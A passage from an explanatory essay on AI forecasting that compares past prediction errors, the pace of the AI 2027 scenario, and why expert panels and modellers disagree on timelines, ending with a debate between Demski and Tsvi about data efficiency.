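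By contrast, Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now. Earlier, several prominent researchers had predicted large changes that did not come. In 1965, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, expected machines to be capable of any human work within twenty years. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists because he expected AI to outperform them within five years, but hospitals still employ them. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which proved too early for the software industry as a whole.

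*AI 2027* is in the middle. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. Todd points out, however, that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by September 2026, while the scenario gave the leading company only $38 billion. Lifland said in an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Todd describes the scenario as the single path its writers thought most likely, which came earlier than their median. Progress at 75% of that pace is therefore a smaller error than it sounds.

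If somebody turns data-efficient generalisation into a popular benchmark, developers will train for it, and forecasts may again be too late. The broad version, in which a model joins a company and learns an unfamiliar job from a few months of records, is more like driving or radiology, where forecasts have usually been too early. Todd's evidence comes from one period of unusually fast progress, and mostly from tests that companies were trying hard to pass.

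### Why do panels and modellers disagree by decades?

The forecasts differ partly because they date different milestones. The expert panel's AGI has to outperform top professionals across most non-physical work at a limited cost, while the AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher only has to do one kind of work. The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as technology allows, whereas a panel member may account for regulation, recessions and wars.

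Different definitions can't explain the whole gap, because the project's own forecast for AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work is still about two decades earlier than the panel's date. The largest remaining difference is probably whether forecasters account for AI speeding up AI research. Modellers who include this feedback get years of progress within months once AI systems take over the research, which people who reason from the history of other technologies see little reason to expect. The two groups also had different evidence. The panel answered in April and May 2026, six months before METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, and the survey of AI researchers was more than 18 months old when it came out.

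People's forecasts also seem to depend on their surroundings. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Staff may know more because they see unreleased models and use AI all day, but they have also chosen to work at a company whose leaders expect rapid progress. Surveys of published researchers may lean towards later dates, since AI companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

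Demski is unusually open about how the people he talks to influence his forecasts. In his debate with Tsvi, he says that his median date for superintelligence is decades away after talking with some colleagues, but only years away after talking with Kokotajlo. When he wrote this in 2025, he leaned towards the earlier dates and gave about a 50% chance that AI that rapidly improves itself without limit would exist by 2029.

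The two also disagree about data efficiency. Tsvi regards models' poor data efficiency and weak performance on truly new tasks as signs that they lack many of the ideas that evolution found. He asks why success at more and more familiar tasks should lead anyone to expect success at unfamiliar ones. Demski agrees that models have these weaknesses but doesn't think they are fundamental. He changed his mind when he read about BabyLM, which he took as proof that transformers can reach GPT-2's level with about as much text as a child hears. He thinks companies that run short of data could use similar methods, and that their models might then generalise better.

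BabyLM mainly tests grammar, so it is weak support for so much optimism. Demski's other argument is stronger. Researchers trying to make AI more capable can fail and try again as often as they like, so they don't need a complete theory of what is missing. That is a good reason to expect an eventual solution, but we can't use it to estimate how many attempts it will take.
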